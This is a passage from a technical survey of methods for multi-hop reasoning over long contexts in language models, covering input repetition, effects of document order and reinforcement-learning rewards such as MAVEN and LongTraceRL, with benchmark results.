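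Decoder-only models use a left-to-right mask, which BERT didn't, so they can't use later sentences when processing earlier ones. One remedy is to change the mask, but this requires access to the model and further training. Another is to include the text twice in the prompt, which requires no change to the model.

If sentence 6 of the bell passage comes before sentence 1, the vectors for sentence 6 can't include the fact that Voss cast the bell. If the passage is repeated, the vectors for sentence 6 in the second copy can include that fact, because sentence 1 has already appeared in the first copy. Yu, Kim and colleagues (2024) proved in *Unleashing Multi-Hop Reasoning Potential in Large Language Models* that *k* copies are enough for any order of *k* supporting documents. For example, if a model should read A, B, C but the text has them as C, B, A, it can read A in the first copy, B in the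 second and C in the third.

Yu and colleagues tested whether order matters by giving four models only the supporting documents, in every possible order. The gap in F1 between the best and the worst order was at least 10 points and reached 26 as the number of hops grew. But they picked the best and worst order separately for each question, according to how probable the model found the correct answer. Random variation alone would then produce a gap, and a wider one for four hops, which allow 24 orders, than for two hops, which allow only two. The result therefore may not contradict Huang and colleagues, who found that order barely mattered for models without fine-tuning.

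The effect of repetition doesn't have this problem. The table shows F1 with one, two and three copies of the full context, distractors included.

| Question type | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, comparison | 49.3 → 46.9 → 50.5 | 62.0 → 67.0 → 63.4 | 66.9 → 64.7 → 66.5 |
| HotpotQA, bridge | 61.2 → 66.8 → 70.5 | 61.7 → 70.3 → 71.6 | 68.7 → 72.7 → 74.1 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA, bridge and comparison combined | 34.9 → 65.1 → 68.2 | 39.5 → 64.5 → 68.0 | 61.0 → 67.0 → 68.8 |
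| MuSiQue, two hops | 32.1 → 39.1 → 43.6 | 33.6 → 44.8 → 46.1 | 45.3 → 52.5 → 52.7 |
| MuSiQue, four hops | 27.1 → 34.1 → 36.1 | 37.5 → 45.1 → 45.9 | 40.0 → 42.5 → 42.9 |

On HotpotQA, repetition helps more with bridge questions than with comparison questions, as expected if it helps a model connect one document to the next. Other results fit this theory less well. Two copies already cover both orders of two documents, yet Llama gained another 4.5 points on two-hop MuSiQue questions from a third copy. It gained only 2.0 points on four-hop questions, where the theory predicts a larger gain. Repetition probably helps in other ways too, such as by giving a model a second chance to find a document it missed.

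Repeating the input can also repeat irrelevant text. In an artificial task about lists of numbers, Qwen2.5 7B improved with the first few copies of the input and then got worse with more. When the input contained no irrelevant lists, extra copies did not make it worse.

Repeating the prompt also helps with tasks other than multi-hop questions. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, sent the whole prompt twice to seven commercial models and found significant gains in 47 of 70 tests, with no significant losses. Padding the prompt with full stops to the same length didn't help, so the gains came from the repeated content. When they told the models to think step by step, the gains mostly disappeared (5 gains, 1 loss and 22 ties). Leviathan and colleagues note that reasoning often begins by restating parts of the prompt. Repetition may therefore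 add little for current models in thinking mode.

Repeating the input takes more memory and computation as the text gets longer. A second copy doubles the memory a model needs for its input and quadruples the computation for attention, according to *PARTREP* (2026), and a prompt that fills more than half of the context window can't be repeated in full. PARTREP repeats only the tokens that are hardest to predict from their surroundings. It keeps most of the gains with 59.4% of the memory of full repetition, or about a fifth more than a single copy needs. Fine-tuning may increase the benefit, since *Sequence Repetition Enhances Token Embeddings and Improves Sequence Labeling* (2026) found that models have to train on repeated input to make full use of it, at least for labelling individual words.

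### Training on scattered evidence

Since 2025, most new work has used reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to the same question, a program scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. *QwenLong-L1* (2025) describes itself as the first such framework for reasoning over long inputs. In GRPO, the usual algorithm, an answer with reward *r*ᵢ counts according to how far it is above or below the average of its group:

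$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If two of eight answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, each correct answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight are right or all are wrong, there is nothing to learn from comparing them, so developers usually discard questions that are too easy or too hard.

Rewarding a model only for its answer also reinforces shortcuts. *LongTraceRL* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that correctly answered "Moroccan-Swedish" after identifying the wrong song at an earlier hop ("Love Game" instead of "Just Dance"). An answer-only reward would have given this response full credit.

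Gao and Marttinen (2026) also reward the handling of evidence in *MAVEN: Evidence-State Rewards for Long-Context Reasoning*. They built most of their training inputs from 6,000 HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue questions, and took another 3,000 from an existing long-document dataset. They expanded each short multi-hop question into an input of 8,000 to 64,000 tokens by surrounding its gold documents with distractors. Some distractors were random documents, and others were passages that a large model wrote to share names or relations with the true chain but lead to a wrong conclusion. They dropped any question for which a single piece of evidence was worth more than 80% as much as the full set.

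The model being trained keeps a list of evidence, which it edits before it answers. It can *add* a passage, *drop* one, or *link* two by explaining how they work together. To score these actions, a second, fixed model estimates how well the list *E* predicts the correct answer:

$$V(E) = \frac{\ell(\varnothing) - \ell(E)}{\ell(\varnothing)}$$

Here ℓ(*E*) is the average negative log-probability of the answer's tokens given the question and the list, and ℓ(∅) is the same average with an empty list. The published formula adds a tiny constant to the denominator. *V* is 0 if the list doesn't help and 1 if it makes the answer certain.

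Suppose that for the bell question, sentence 1 alone has a value of 0, sentence 6 alone has 0.5, and the two together have 0.9. The model adds sentence 1, then sentence 6, and links them.

- **Add.** The reward is 0.6 times the immediate gain in *V*, capped at 0.3, plus 0.4 times the amount *V* would lose if the passage were missing from the final list. Sentence 1 brings no immediate gain, but the final list would lose 0.4 without it, so adding it earns 0.16. Adding sentence 6 earns 0.54.
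- **Link.** The reward is the extra value of having both passages over having each separately, here 0.9 − 0.5 − 0 = 0.4. Two passages with the same information would earn nothing.
- **Drop.** The reward is the change in *V*. Removing the sentence about Jonas Reck should raise it, and removing sentence 6 would lower it.

The second part of the add reward matters most for multi-hop questions, because it rewards adding a sentence that seems useless until the model finds the other sentence needed alongside it. Training applies each reward only to the words the model wrote to perform that action, so the model can be penalised for a bad addition and still be rewarded for correcting it later.

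This table gives percentage accuracy on LongBench v2. The fourth column is a control in which the model could use the same actions and was rewarded for a correct final list, but not for individual actions.

| Model | Before training | Answer reward only | Answer and final list | MAVEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.9 | 32.0 | 33.1 | 36.6 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 38.0 | 38.8 | 40.3 | 43.5 |
| Qwen3 30B | 43.7 | 43.5 | 44.8 | 48.8 |

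MAVEN beats the control by 3 to 4 points on LongBench v2 for every model, so the rewards for single actions seem to help. But these scores are weak evidence about scattered sentences, because Tao and colleagues found that LongBench v2 questions seldom depend on evidence spread through the document. LongReason is a better test because it takes short reasoning problems and spreads their key information through a longer text. On LongReason, MAVEN led the control by 1.0 to 3.5 points at 32,000 tokens and by 2.1 to 6.9 points at 128,000.

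The method needs questions with known, checkable answers. Preparing and training all three models took about 1,250 GPU-hours. The scoring model may also have already learned some answers, which makes its estimates of *V* noisier, but a version designed to reduce this problem improved accuracy by only 0.6 points.

Training on harder questions can take the place of finer-grained rewards. In *LoongRL*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) rewarded only the answer but hid the question in the text. The prompt gives a random 32-character key, which the text pairs with a second key, and so on until the last key leads to the question. Other chains lead to the wrong questions, so the model has to follow the right chain across the text before it can start on the multi-hop question.

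After training on inputs of about 16,000 tokens, Qwen2.5 7B's score on five question-answering datasets rose from 48.9 to 72.4, and the 14B version's rose from 53.1 to 74.2. The 7B model reached 66.2 when trained on ordinary multi-hop questions instead of the hidden questions, so most of its gain doesn't come from the hidden questions. The training questions came from three of the five test datasets. Scores rose 40.6 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA, which generates its questions from templates, and 13.9 and 17.6 points on the two datasets that weren't used in training.

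Lin and colleagues went further with both the questions and the rewards. They made 2,815 eight-hop questions by following links through Wikipedia, and placed the evidence in inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. They took distractors from a recorded agent's search for the answer, starting with documents it opened but didn't cite, then adding documents it saw in the results and ignored. A correct answer earned 70% of the reward, and the other 30% depended on how many of the chain's intermediate names the response mentioned. Wrong answers earned nothing, so a model couldn't get a reward just by listing names at random.

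The average score on five long-text benchmarks rose from 53.3 to 59.0 for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, from 60.5 to 63.7 for a 30-billion-parameter one, and from 42.7 to 43.8 for a third model. With the same questions and gold documents, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 55.7 with random distractors and 59.0 with the agent's distractors. Without the reward for intermediate names, it scored only 53.7.

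The same study retrained these models on LoongRL's data. The 4-billion-parameter model didn't improve, the 30-billion one gained 2.8 points and the third lost 2.6. These models already wrote out long reasoning, whereas Qwen2.5 did not, so LoongRL's original gains may largely reflect a model learning to write out its reasoning. The 30-billion model's score after training on LoongRL's data came within 0.4 points of its score after training on LongTraceRL's, a difference too small to interpret when one of the benchmarks has only 100 questions.

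### Matching remedies to causes

When a model fails to recognise a supporting sentence, it needs a better search. Selecting sentences first helps if the selector can recognise the second supporting sentence, which usually requires knowing the bridge entity. S2G's second round of scoring, sub-questions written one hop at a time, and agents that search again after each discovery all supply that knowledge. Rewarding a model for finding evidence addresses the same problem by training the model itself. After MAVEN's training, Qwen2.5 14B's final lists contained more than 85% of the gold passages on a set of 150 test questions, and fewer distractors than after simpler training.

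Two-way masks, repeated input and links between documents are meant to reduce synthesis failures by letting one supporting sentence change how the network represents another. MAVEN's link reward has the same purpose, but removing it also made the model collect less of the evidence, so the reward doesn't only help with connecting sentences. Written reasoning can help with both collecting and connecting evidence, and it probably makes some of the other remedies redundant.

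Very few of these remedies have been tested with evidence at varying distances. In the placement experiments, GPT-3.5 did worse when the documents were separated, and chain-of-thought prompts and summaries did little to reduce that loss. Fine-tuning may only have weakened position bias.

The experiments on QUARK, S2G, Transformer-XH and the reinforcement-learning methods didn't vary the distance between supporting sentences on its own. Yu and colleagues moved the supporting documents through the input and found that repetition helped most when they were in the middle, but they kept the documents together. MAVEN's results on LongReason come closest to testing distance, because the key information spreads out as the text gets longer. But the total length grows too, so the larger gains at 128,000 tokens could come from handling more text rather than wider gaps.
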